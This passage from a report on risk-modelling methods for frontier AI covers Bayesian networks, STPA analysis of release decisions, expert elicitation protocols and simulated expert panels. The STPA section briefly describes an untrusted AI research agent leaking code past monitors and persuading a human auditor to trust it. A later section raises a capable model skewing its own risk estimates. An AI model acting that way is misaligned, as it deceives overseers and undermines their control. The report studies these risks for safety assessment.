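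Murray and colleagues leave other links out of their model, including the one between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.10, and the number of attempts a year is equally likely to be 20 or 60. The expected number of successes is 2.4 a year if the two are independent and 3.2 if they always rise together. Analysts can describe such a link with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions without representing the cause of the link. The team left copulas out for simplicity, and using them would require still more estimates from the experts.

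### Bayesian networks and the chance of crossing a threshold

Where analysts know the common cause, they can add it to the model directly as a variable. In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, with arrows to the nodes it influences. Each node has a *conditional probability table*, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

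For the hospital attack, the first node is whether the AI model gives attackers expert-level help, which has a 0.5 chance. Arrows lead from it to three steps: getting in, staying hidden and disabling the backups. The table for each step has two rows, a 0.6 chance of success with expert-level help and a 0.2 chance without it. The chance that all three steps succeed is still 0.112, but the diagram shows why they tend to succeed or fail together.

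The network can also absorb evidence. Suppose evaluators run a hacking test that a model with expert-level ability passes 90% of the time and a weaker one 30% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of expert-level help:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The chance of a successful attack rises from 0.112 to 0.164. If the model fails the test, the probability of expert-level help falls to 0.125 and the chance of a successful attack falls to 0.034. Neither update requires new estimates for the three steps.

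Jackson and colleagues compare the six-step method with a proposal from an earlier paper led by Jackson. The six-step method estimates the damage from selected scenarios, while the earlier proposal uses networks of this kind to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold, which could then trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. If the limit in the example were three successful attacks a year, 40 attempts would produce about 8.6 with expert-level help and 0.3 without. The chance of exceeding the limit is therefore 50% before the test and 75% after a pass. The proposal also represents defences as separate nodes, so that a regulator can see how far the result depends on them.

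The nine cyber models are formally Bayesian networks too, but simplified ones. They estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds and cannot reliably estimate other probabilities, such as how likely one step is given that another has failed. Fuller networks can, but they need large probability tables. A node with five yes-or-no influences needs a table of 32 rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to fill in most of these rows with hardly any data to go on.

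Feedback is harder still to model, because the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. A wave of successful attacks would lead hospitals to improve their backups, which would lower the success rate and might send the attackers elsewhere. Analysts can represent this by copying the network for each month and letting January's attacks influence February's defences. This requires many more tables and an estimate of how quickly hospitals react.

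### Numbers that nobody can check yet

Most current risk models treat defences as fixed, so they go out of date as attackers and defenders adapt. They would need frequent updates, but participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the field has the resources for this.

A deeper problem is the lack of outcomes to test estimates against. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that matter most here have not happened. Cyber-attacks have the best outcome data, but even there, reported losses for the same kind of incident vary widely between sources. Analysts are also losing their baseline, because once most attackers use AI in ways that leave no trace, past incidents will no longer show what attackers can do without it. Measuring uplift may then require trials with recruited participants.

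Unchecked numbers are also persuasive. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. Analysts can respond with a sensitivity analysis, varying each input across its plausible range to see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of attackers hardly changes the result, an error in that input is tolerable, but if the result changes a lot, the company knows to investigate that input. This tests only the inputs, so a stable result can still be wrong if the model lacks an important route to harm.

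Another response is to build several models with different assumptions. Agreement between them should raise confidence in the result, and analysts can learn from any disagreement which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where forecasters average several models and give more weight to those that predict better. The comparison is limited because forecasters learn every day which model did well, while analysts of AI risk have no outcomes to check against and so have little basis for the weights. Models that rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts may also agree because they share a mistake.

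The best defence is the more modest claim that models can rank safeguards the same way even when their damage estimates differ. Yearly damage may be €10 million in one model and €200 million in another, while in both an output filter prevents more of it than a stricter sign-up process. The company can then act on the ranking without knowing which total is right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

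A ranking cannot show whether a risk is acceptable. If the limit is €50 million, one of those models puts the AI system's risk within it and the other does not. Existing models are poorly suited to resolving this because they cover only some of the ways in which harm could happen, which is why the workshop participants saw many of them as lower bounds. The nine cyber models are also lower bounds, since Murray and colleagues set the allowance for routes missing from their diagrams to zero. A lower bound can show that a company has exceeded a risk limit, but not that it has stayed within it.

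### Guarantees that do not rest on a probability

Touzet and colleagues propose using probabilities for the broad range of risks and fixed guarantees for outcomes that society will not accept at all. They base this on a review of five fields (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines), each of which combines the two in some form. To give a fixed guarantee, engineers assume that a severe accident has begun, often along with another failure, and show that the system stays within set limits. The system either passes or fails, regardless of how unlikely the accident is.

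The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight goes furthest by accepting no probability estimates, because nobody can verify them. Its officials instead certify a boat on facts they can verify, such as tests of materials. Banks, by contrast, manage most risks with probabilities, but regulators also require them to show that they would survive a fixed scenario such as a deep recession.

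In the hospital case, a guarantee of this kind might be a backup physically disconnected from the network. Attackers with only network access cannot reach it, however good their AI model is. A signatory has no comparable guarantee for its model's refusals. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers can't derive a model's behaviour from its design, that models sometimes find ways round the rules they are given, and that nobody can safely stage a catastrophe such as loss of control to see what happens. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

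Their claim that the probability of some harms "must" be zero goes too far if they mean it literally. A submarine's certificate covers only stated conditions, and a disconnected backup loses its protection if an employee plugs it in. The proposed division of labour is more practical. Under it, a company does not use a low estimated probability to excuse the absence of a safeguard against the worst outcomes. Signatories could adopt that rule now, but until they have safeguards they can verify, they would still rely on estimates to judge whether a safeguard works.

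## System-theoretic process analysis of models and their developers

An estimate of how well a filter works assumes that the company still runs the filter it tested. Suppose a signatory tests its output filter in March and finds that it stops half the groups that try to misuse the model. In April, engineers change the filter to speed up answers. In May, the release committee approves the release because the March result meets the company's limit. The test was accurate, the engineers did their job and the committee followed its rule, but nobody has tested the changed filter.

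System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding potential accidents before they happen. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, because the parts interact unsafely. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software relied on very sensitive sensors in the legs to tell it when to shut down the engines on landing. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, which was normal, but the software's requirements didn't mention this, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

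A fault tree could include the early shutdown only if the analyst had already thought of it. Leveson and Thomas object that fault trees and event trees reduce behaviour to chains of events, which leaves out feedback and indirect effects. They also object to assigning probabilities to failures, because software and people don't fail at random as worn metal does. The second objection goes too far for the hospital attack, because incident records give some idea of how often staff open fake emails, even though nobody can say whether a particular nurse will.

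Their alternative is to treat safety as a problem of control. A *controller*, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* from it. The controller decides what to do based on its *process model*, which is its picture of the process's state. Accidents often occur when that picture is wrong, according to slides by Thomas (2013), Leveson's co-author. In the example, the committee's picture of the filter was two months old.

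### The four steps applied to a release decision

The controlled system in this example is the developer, and the analysts want to know how it could come to release a model that helps people attack hospitals.

**Losses and hazards.** A *loss* is an outcome that the people involved refuse to accept, such as harm to patients in an attack that succeeded with the model's help. *Hazard* has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in AI risk. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes the handbook's definition, a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. One example is that a model able to give novices usable help with intrusions is on the market without safeguards that stop them. The model's hacking ability alone would not qualify. Inverting the hazard gives a rule for the whole system: the company must never have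 such a model on the market without such safeguards.

**The control structure.** The analysts then map who controls what, and what each controller knows.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Set the risk limit; appoint the committee; halt a release | The committee's summary of the risks |
| Release committee | Approve a release; withdraw a model; order more tests | Evaluation results; reports of misuse |
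| Safety team | Choose the tests; recommend safeguards | The model's answers in tests; usage records |

Engineers carry out the committee's decisions, and the model and its safeguards are at the bottom of the structure. The board sees only the committee's summary, so it cannot tell if the summary is out of date.

**Unsafe control actions.** An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The analysts go through four forms for each control action: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it is unsafe, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough. From each unsafe control action they derive a *safety constraint*, a rule that would prevent it. For "approve a release", the result might be this:

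| Form | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The committee does not approve an update that closes a known gap in the safeguards, and the old version stays on the market | Once the safety team confirms a gap, the committee must approve a fix or withdraw the model within a fixed number of days |
| Given wrongly | The committee approves a model although tests show that novices can get usable help past its safeguards | The committee must not approve a model until its safeguards pass tests by people trying to get round them |
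| Wrong time or order | The committee approves a version before the safety team has tested it | Approval must not take effect until the committee has results for that exact version |
| Wrong duration | The approval stays in force after engineers change the filter or connect the model to new tools | Approval must lapse when the model, its safeguards or its tools change, until the committee renews it |

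In the "not given" row, holding back the release leaves the public with the weaker version. This row is easy to overlook because holding back a release looks cautious. Other control actions need the same analysis. For example, if the safety team orders three weeks of attempts to break the filter but ends them after two days because the launch is near, the duration is wrong, and the constraint would be a minimum amount of testing.

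**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and how a safe one might fail to have its effect. The committee might approve an untested version for several reasons:

- Engineers changed the filter after the test, and it was nobody's task to inform the committee.
- The results take three weeks, but the company has already announced the launch date.
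- The safety team knows about the change but has no authority to stop the release.

In a different scenario, the committee correctly approves the model on condition that the filter is on, but engineers leave it off for business customers who complained about delays.

Each scenario needs its own remedy. For the outdated test, the release software could compare the identifiers of the tested version and the version about to go live, and block the release if they differ. This check would not supply the missing authority, which only the board can grant.

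This last step relies most on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for it, partly because newcomers get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### What analysts have done with AI

Mylius applied the four steps to a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, a company uses an AI agent for its own research but does not know whether it can trust the agent, so it uses automatic monitors and human checks to prevent the agent from leaking the company's code. Mylius listed 18 hazards, focused on one, and worked out loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

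Some of the causes were technical, such as a software bug that stopped a safeguard from working, with no check to reveal the failure. Others were human or organisational. Security staff might spot a leak but delay the shutdown because research managers want to finish an urgent project. A human auditor might let suspicious work through because the agent had persuaded them to trust it. This can happen only if the agent can communicate with the auditor and the auditor is open to persuasion, so an analyst who studied the software and the staff separately could miss it.

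According to Mylius, the analysis made explicit several factors that, if addressed, would strengthen the safety case. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius concedes that other systematic methods might have found the same factors. The exercise shows that STPA produces relevant questions about an AI company's safeguards, but not that it finds more than a careful fault tree would, because nobody drew one for comparison.

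*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani et al., 2024) adapts STPA to systems built on machine learning, in guidelines called PHASE. It keeps the four steps but widens the range of losses, because many of the harms these systems cause fall outside the deaths, property damage and pollution that engineers designed STPA to address. The wider range matters for signatories because the Code also covers risks to fundamental rights and the harmful manipulation of large populations. Mylius describes the paper's case studies as concerning narrow systems, so they are only indirect evidence about general-purpose models.

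The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that most earlier studies covered only a system's operation after deployment. This is usually enough to identify root causes in traditional machines, but a machine-learning system can also acquire faults during development. To address this, the survey proposes an extended method called DeepSTPA and demonstrates it on automatic emergency braking in cars. For a general-purpose model, an analysis limited to operation would likewise omit the release committee's decision, which is made before the model is in use.

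### A blind test on a reactor's cooling system

Nuclear power provides a more demanding test. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared several methods of finding hazards in digital control systems after its members complained that the traditional ones worked poorly. EPRI presented the results to a subcommittee of US reactor safety advisers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) records the discussion.

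For the STPA part, EPRI's Bruce Geddes gave a diagram of an emergency cooling system to two MIT researchers, Blandine Antoine and John Thomas, who co-authored the handbook. He did not tell them that a system of this kind had repeatedly switched itself off during a routine test at a plant.

The cooling pump in that system runs on a steam turbine. To protect the turbine, the software shuts it down by closing a valve if its speed reaches 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) before an "enable" signal arrives. A turbine starting from a standstill cannot reach that speed before the signal. At the plant, however, a leaking valve had kept the turbine turning at about 700 rpm, so it reached 1,000 rpm too early and the software shut it down. The operators tried two or three times with the same result. Their display showed the flow of water but not the speed of the turbine.

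Within about three days, the researchers returned a list of ways the system could misbehave, which included the actual cause. Geddes claimed that fault trees and FMEA would not have revealed it. He also said that everything had worked exactly as designed, but one adviser objected that the leaking valve had not. Thomas answered that the designers knew valves leak, and that the surprise was how the software's logic responded to the leak.

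The result is impressive, but it falls well short of a controlled comparison. It concerns one incident, the analysts were STPA specialists, and the people who judged their list already knew the cause. The judges stopped the exercise when they saw that cause on the list, so nobody measured how many of the other items were real dangers. The analysts had also examined only one of the system's control actions.

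STPA's supporters describe the exercise more grandly. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides, calls it a "blind study to test multiple methods". In the testimony, Geddes describes the MIT researchers' work as "blind". He also says his own team tried older methods on a different incident, a failure in a plant's cooling-water pumps. The plant had already reported the cause of that failure.

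The older methods did well there. A fault tree showed that losing two communication modules would stop too many pumps. A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), in which a team reviews a design using prompts for possible deviations, then identified how both modules could fail together. At the plant, a technician had dropped a screw that caused a short circuit. Engineers with 30 years' experience had missed this possibility when they used FMEA.

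EPRI therefore recommended combining methods. The same team repeated in a later presentation, according to an NRC record, that no single method was sufficient. This is more cautious than the handbook's claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. For details, the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method.

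### Probabilities, labour and the analyst

STPA does not produce probabilities. The release table does not show whether an outdated test is more likely to cause harm than an overdue fix. Mylius suggests ranking unsafe control actions by the hazards they lead to, which helps with severity but not likelihood. A signatory that used only STPA would still have to produce the estimate Measure 3.4 requires.

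The developer could, however, use STPA to check the estimate. The filter's failure rate applies only if the tested filter is running, and the loss scenarios describe how it might not be. NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade body, has proposed a way to combine STPA with insights from probabilistic risk assessment.

The analysis can also become very large. The control structure above has eight control actions with four forms each, which gives 32 questions. If the analysts also check every combination of five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the filter has changed and whether a rival has just launched a model, each question becomes 32, for a total of 1,024. The EPRI exercise used tables of this kind. One of the advisers, John Stetkar, called STPA "nothing more than a truth table" and warned that people lose interest long before the last row. Thomas replied that the table is only half of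 the method and that analysts can shorten it, as with the one on the screen, which came down to about seven rows.

Experience elsewhere suggests that developers can afford this analysis. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Had Google known of these earlier, it would probably have avoided at least four major incidents. Their time would be a small expense for a company that spends far more on training a single model.

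The dependence on the analyst is harder to remove, because someone still has to judge whether each combination is dangerous, as Stetkar pointed out. The best evidence on this comes from *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021), which reports on seminars and workshops with 59 of the regulator's staff. They learned the concepts and found real flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and small teams with varied backgrounds could reach consistent results. However, Thomas is one of the method's developers and led the project. In their own section of the report, the staff said they did not yet understand what determines the quality of an STPA and had no criteria for judging the people who carry one out.

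A company's own management can be harder to analyse than equipment such as a cooling pump, because people may not disclose how they influence decisions. If the chief executive can telephone the committee and demand a release, the control structure should include that call. But employees who know about such calls may not want to record them in a document that the AI Office can read, and an outside analyst may never hear of them.

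### Attackers outside the company

The method does not fit misuse well, because the company has little control over the people who attack hospitals. It can monitor and suspend their accounts, but it can't control what they do in the hospital's network and usually gets no feedback from there. If the company lets people download the model, it also loses control over how they use it, and it can't withdraw a mistaken approval from those who already have a copy.

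The release-pipeline example by Touzet and colleagues shows how analysts can include an attacker anyway. An automatic checker approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the human who could overrule it acts too late. The attacker appears only as the source of the request and the person who benefits, while the analysis concentrates on the checker and the human. This helps analysts improve the safeguards, but they learn little about how many such attackers exist or what they would try next. Thomas mentions STPA-Sec, an extension for cybersecurity, but it was outside the scope of the project with the regulator's staff.

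Loss of control suits the method better, because the Code describes that risk in almost the same terms STPA uses. With this risk, the possible adversary is inside the control structure. In Mylius's example it is an AI agent, and the company gives it tasks, watches its output and can switch it off.

### Whether the output specifies pathways

STPA is structured, but the Code's definition of risk modelling also requires specifying pathways to harm, which a table of unsafe control actions does not do. For example, "The committee approves an untested version" describes a mistake but not how it could harm anyone.

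A completed loss scenario comes much closer to the Code's definition. It runs from the April change to the filter, through the committee's outdated understanding and its approval, to a dangerous model on the market. STPA allows the analyst to stop there, because its definition of a hazard assumes the worst about everything that follows, which in the hospital case runs from the intrusion to the injured patients. An analysis that omits these steps probably still falls short of the definition, since the risk has not yet materialised when the model goes on the market.

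STPA's lack of probabilities matters less under Measure 3.3 than under Touzet and colleagues' definition of risk modelling. Their definition includes estimation, so STPA covers only half of it, but the Code treats estimation as a separate step. A company would also have a weak case for objecting that a careless committee is not a risk from the *model*, because the Model Report has to describe the risk with safeguards in place, and whether they stay in place depends on the company's decisions.

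A signatory can close the gap with the combination EPRI's team recommended. The team started with a fault tree for the whole plant, used it to identify what the digital system must not do, and treated that behaviour as the loss in an STPA. For the hospital attack, a bow-tie would cover the path from the model's help to patient harm, and STPA would cover how the company could release the model with its own barriers missing, weakened or untested.

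## Structured expert workshops

Two companies could draw the same bow-tie diagram for the hospital attack and run the same STPA on their release committees, yet send the AI Office very different risk estimates. No records show how often a low-skilled group using a capable model breaks into a hospital's network, so each company has to ask experts, and its estimate depends on which experts it asks and under what rules.

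Some analysts would make the elicitation protocol, rather than the diagram, the core of the state of the art, because someone has to use judgement to fill in any diagram, and unaided judgement is often bad. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke review 33 applications in which experts also answered test questions with known answers. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the probabilities they gave matched how often they turned out to be right. A company that informally consults one or two specialists can't tell whether they are accurate. Following a protocol at least gives it a record of who made the judgements, on what grounds, and where they disagreed.

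The argument for expert elicitation is strongest for biological weapons. Experts on cyber-attacks can consult decades of breach reports, but no comparable database of biological attacks exists, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls elicitation "the critical source of uplift estimates" in that field. However, Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to start from. They also see the growing use of elicitation as partly a way to make up for weak tests of AI models.

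### How a workshop runs

The SaferAI team used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) for one of its nine cyber models, the one on ransomware attacks against small firms. For the hospital attack, the protocol would run roughly like this.

**Selection.** The organiser first lists the kinds of knowledge the panel needs. Here it might need people who have restored hospital systems after an attack, people who study criminal groups and people who test AI models. Recruiting them is hard. The SaferAI team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

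In the briefing, every expert receives the whole risk model, the evidence about the AI system and exact definitions. The definitions need to be exact because if one expert pictures a large university hospital and another a rural clinic, they are answering different questions.

**Private first estimates.** Each expert first makes estimates alone, which keeps them from simply following the most senior person. They give written reasons for each figure and range. The ransomware model needed estimates for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 sets of figures per expert.

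**Discussion.** A facilitator shows the experts the panel's answers and focuses on their disagreements. For example, one expert might put the chance of getting into the network at 0.2 because she assumes that every login needs a second code, while another says 0.6 because he knows that hospitals exempt old equipment. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study that used the same protocol, the discussion is meant to clarify ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach a consensus.

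**Revision and aggregation.** The experts then revise or keep their first estimates, again in private. The organiser combines the final estimates, often giving each expert equal weight, for use in the simulation.

The workshop record should keep each expert's final estimate with its explanation, because an average leaves out the reasons for disagreement. Suppose eight experts put the chance at between 0.3 and 0.45, and the ninth says 0.8 because she expects the model to find flaws in medical devices that nobody updates. Her reason may point to a missing branch in the fault tree.

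The procedure doesn't prevent every mistake. In the ransomware study, one expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The SaferAI team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation was strong for some experts (0.8) but almost absent for others (0.08). An expert far from the average may still be the one who is right.

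### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method

IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies more on a meeting of the experts, while Roger Cooke's *classical model* relies on testing them.

| Method | How experts interact | How the organiser gets one result | What happens to disagreement |
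|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds | Mean or median of the last round | It shows in the spread of the answers |
| IDEA | Private estimates before and after a discussion | Average of the second estimates | It stays in the second estimates |
| SHELF | Private judgements, then a meeting with a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution | The group has to settle it |
| Classical model | Little or none needed | Average weighted by performance on test questions | Experts who tested badly count for little |

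In SHELF, the group looks for the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. This suits a company that needs a single distribution and the reasons for it, but a forceful participant can sway the group. IDEA seems a better default when a company assesses its own product, because a reviewer can see what each expert thought after the discussion. The organiser can also add Cooke's test questions to IDEA.

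### Weighting experts by their answers

Cooke's method starts with questions from the experts' field whose answers the organiser knows, such as how long hospitals took to restore their systems in a past year. For each one, an expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with even odds, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true answer fall below the low value, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above the high value. Here are three invented experts:

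| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.105 | 2.0 | 0.21 |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.0003 |

The *calibration* score is a p-value, as *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains. It is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. To get it, the analyst compares the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p* (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) over *N* questions:

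2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

For Ben this is 40 × 0.154 = 6.15, and a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a value at least that high about 10.5% of the time. The *information* score rewards narrow ranges, and its values in this example are made up. Hanea and Nane describe how the two scores combine into weights in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

Carl falls below a minimum calibration score, so he gets no weight. Multiplying the scores for the other two gives Ana 82% of the weight and Ben 18%. Ben's ranges are narrower, but he is wrong too often for that to help him.

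Suppose their estimates of the chance of getting into the hospital network are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.90. Equal weights give 0.60, and Cooke's weights give 0.39. With the other figures from the earlier hospital table, the expected number of successful attacks is 3.6 a year under equal weights and 2.3 under Cooke's. The choice of weighting rule could therefore determine whether a company stays within its limit.

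According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weights based on experts' answers to test questions beat equal weights in 32 of 33 professional studies between 2006 and March 2015. But this result is in-sample, meaning that analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to evaluate them, which favours the method. A true out-of-sample test is rarely possible, because organisers mostly ask experts about things that nobody can observe. Analysts instead set the weights with some of the test questions and check them on the rest.

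*Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports that, in a study of whether invasive carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, the weighted combination did somewhat worse on the held-back questions but still beat equal weights. In Resources magazine's *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, Cooke says that he and Colson have shown out-of-sample validity for the professional studies conducted after 2006. Cooke devised the method, so independent replications would be stronger evidence. The record is still better than any the other three protocols have for AI risk, but it does not show that skill at estimating past hospital outages carries over to judging what an unreleased AI model would add.

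A signatory could get better test questions from its own trials of novice hackers. It could ask its panel to predict the results, then give more weight to the members whose predictions were more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a precedent in biology. In August 2025, Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, and it contacted the institute to have experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) predict the results.

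### What panels on AI risk have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist for drawing out an AI model's full abilities, for example through better prompts or access to tools. It contains no rules for questioning experts, although Jan and Charbel, writing on the Alignment Forum, credit the institute with a protocol for expert elicitation. The checklist helps a panel indirectly, since experts who see only the results of careless tests will underestimate the model.

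The largest recent panel is from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study from late 2025. The study recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For AI-enabled weapons and cyber-attacks, experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21% on average, or 12% if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

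The 95% interval around the first figure, 15% to 27.5%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual answers. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. The category also ranges from state weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary tools, so two experts who gave the same number may have imagined different events. A signatory that ran a survey like this would have an estimate for Measure 3.4 but no pathways for Measure 3.3.

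Experts' estimates are easier to use when the questions are specific. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A company could use this fivefold increase directly because it depends on abilities that evaluators can test.

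Different kinds of expert also give different answers. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The exception was natural pathogens, where the medians were close (1% and 0.85%). Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Nobody has shown which group is right about AI, so a company should report the two groups' answers separately.

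Sharing evidence can increase agreement. In the laboratory study, participants' forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. But the trial did not measure the wider risks they were forecasting, so they may have converged on the wrong figure.

### Language models as simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say that a Delphi study with human experts takes months of coordination and specialists' time, which makes it impractical for most risk assessments. They propose giving language models different expert personas and letting them exchange reasons and revise their answers. Jackson and colleagues find it promising that some simulated estimates correlate highly with those of human experts or with known answers.

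However, a simulated panel's estimates can correlate highly with those of human experts and still be far off. If human experts estimate the damage from three attacks at €10 million, €20 million and €40 million, and the simulated panel gives €3 million, €6 million and €12 million, the correlation is perfect but every figure is 70% too low. The simulated estimates could be used to rank the attacks, but not to judge whether their damage exceeds a limit. Both conclusions assume that the human estimates are right, which nobody can check for most AI risks.

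SaferAI's cyber models show how such errors can mislead. In the two scenarios without uplift (state espionage and ransomware against large firms), the estimated risk fell when attackers used current AI. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, but also because they tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Suppose an attack without AI costs €1 million nine times out of ten and €50 million otherwise, an average of €5.9 million. An estimate of €1 million to €2 million with AI would look like a large fall in risk, but only because it leaves out the rare €50 million case.

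The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human ones, perhaps because all five were the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different instructions. They sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they had been told it could also solve the easier ones.

The arrangement was also circular. In the scenarios with current AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was estimating the danger of a system as capable as itself, because its own score on one of the two benchmarks represented the capability of the attackers' system. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise such a task and skew their answers. There is no evidence that this happened here, but a company would find it hard to rule out for its own model.

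Simulated experts are useful for finding missing steps and trying out questions before a workshop. If a release decision depends on their estimates, a human panel also needs to answer at least a sample of the same questions. Even with that check, policymakers may distrust the simulated estimates.

### Who gets onto the panel

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought meaningful estimates require people who know both the hazard and AI, and that such people are very rare. Forecasters might fill part of the gap, but it is unclear whether they can judge technical questions about uplift. A mixed panel is more realistic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends combining biosecurity experts who can interpret benchmark results with biological weapons specialists and people who work in biodefence. Such a panel needs a discussion round, because the experts who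 interpret the benchmarks have to explain what a score means before the weapons specialists can use it.

The field is also small. Many of the Delphi study's co-authors served on its panel, and the co-authors include Chin, Jackson, Murray and Mylius, who have all proposed or applied risk modelling methods. Agreement among several panels with the same members would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent panels.

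A more serious problem arises when a provider chooses its own panel, because it could invite experts sceptical of the risk, pay them well and brief them only on reassuring tests while following the protocol exactly. Cooke's weights would not correct this, since they apply only to the experts the provider invited. An outside body could choose the experts and the test questions, using criteria that the provider publishes in advance. The provider could also disclose how many people it approached, who declined and what financial ties the members have to it, and let dissenting members publish their reasons.

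## Expert narrative, capability thresholds and safety cases

Suppose the signatory runs one experiment instead of convening a panel. It asks 100 people with little technical skill to break into a copy of a hospital's network, and gives half of them the model with its safeguards removed. If the half with the model does no better than the other half, the signatory has good evidence that the model doesn't help such people get in.

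A result like this can replace a lot of estimating. In the invented figures for the hospital case, the model's help added 1.74 successful attacks a year, which depended on how many groups try, how often staff notice them and how long outages last. If tests show that the model improves none of the steps, and it draws in no extra groups, it adds zero attacks whatever the other figures are, even if the estimated number of groups is wrong by a factor of ten.

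This approach is closest to AI companies' own practice. They describe each threat in prose, set a *capability threshold* (a level of ability at which the threat would become serious), test the model against it, and argue from the results that the risk is acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety policies based on this approach in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve.

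Defenders of this practice can point out that even Murray and colleagues don't want companies to base decisions on their exact figures. A number built on guesses is no better founded than the word "low", even though it looks more rigorous. Estimating probabilities also takes time that specialists could spend testing a model's safeguards.

Formal models, like prose, also go out of date within months. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a new model, Claude Opus 5, came out between those dates, so the report was already out of date when it was published. Revising hundreds of probabilities would take longer than revising a chapter of prose, but a table at least shows which rows a new model affects.

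### Anthropic on sabotage and misalignment

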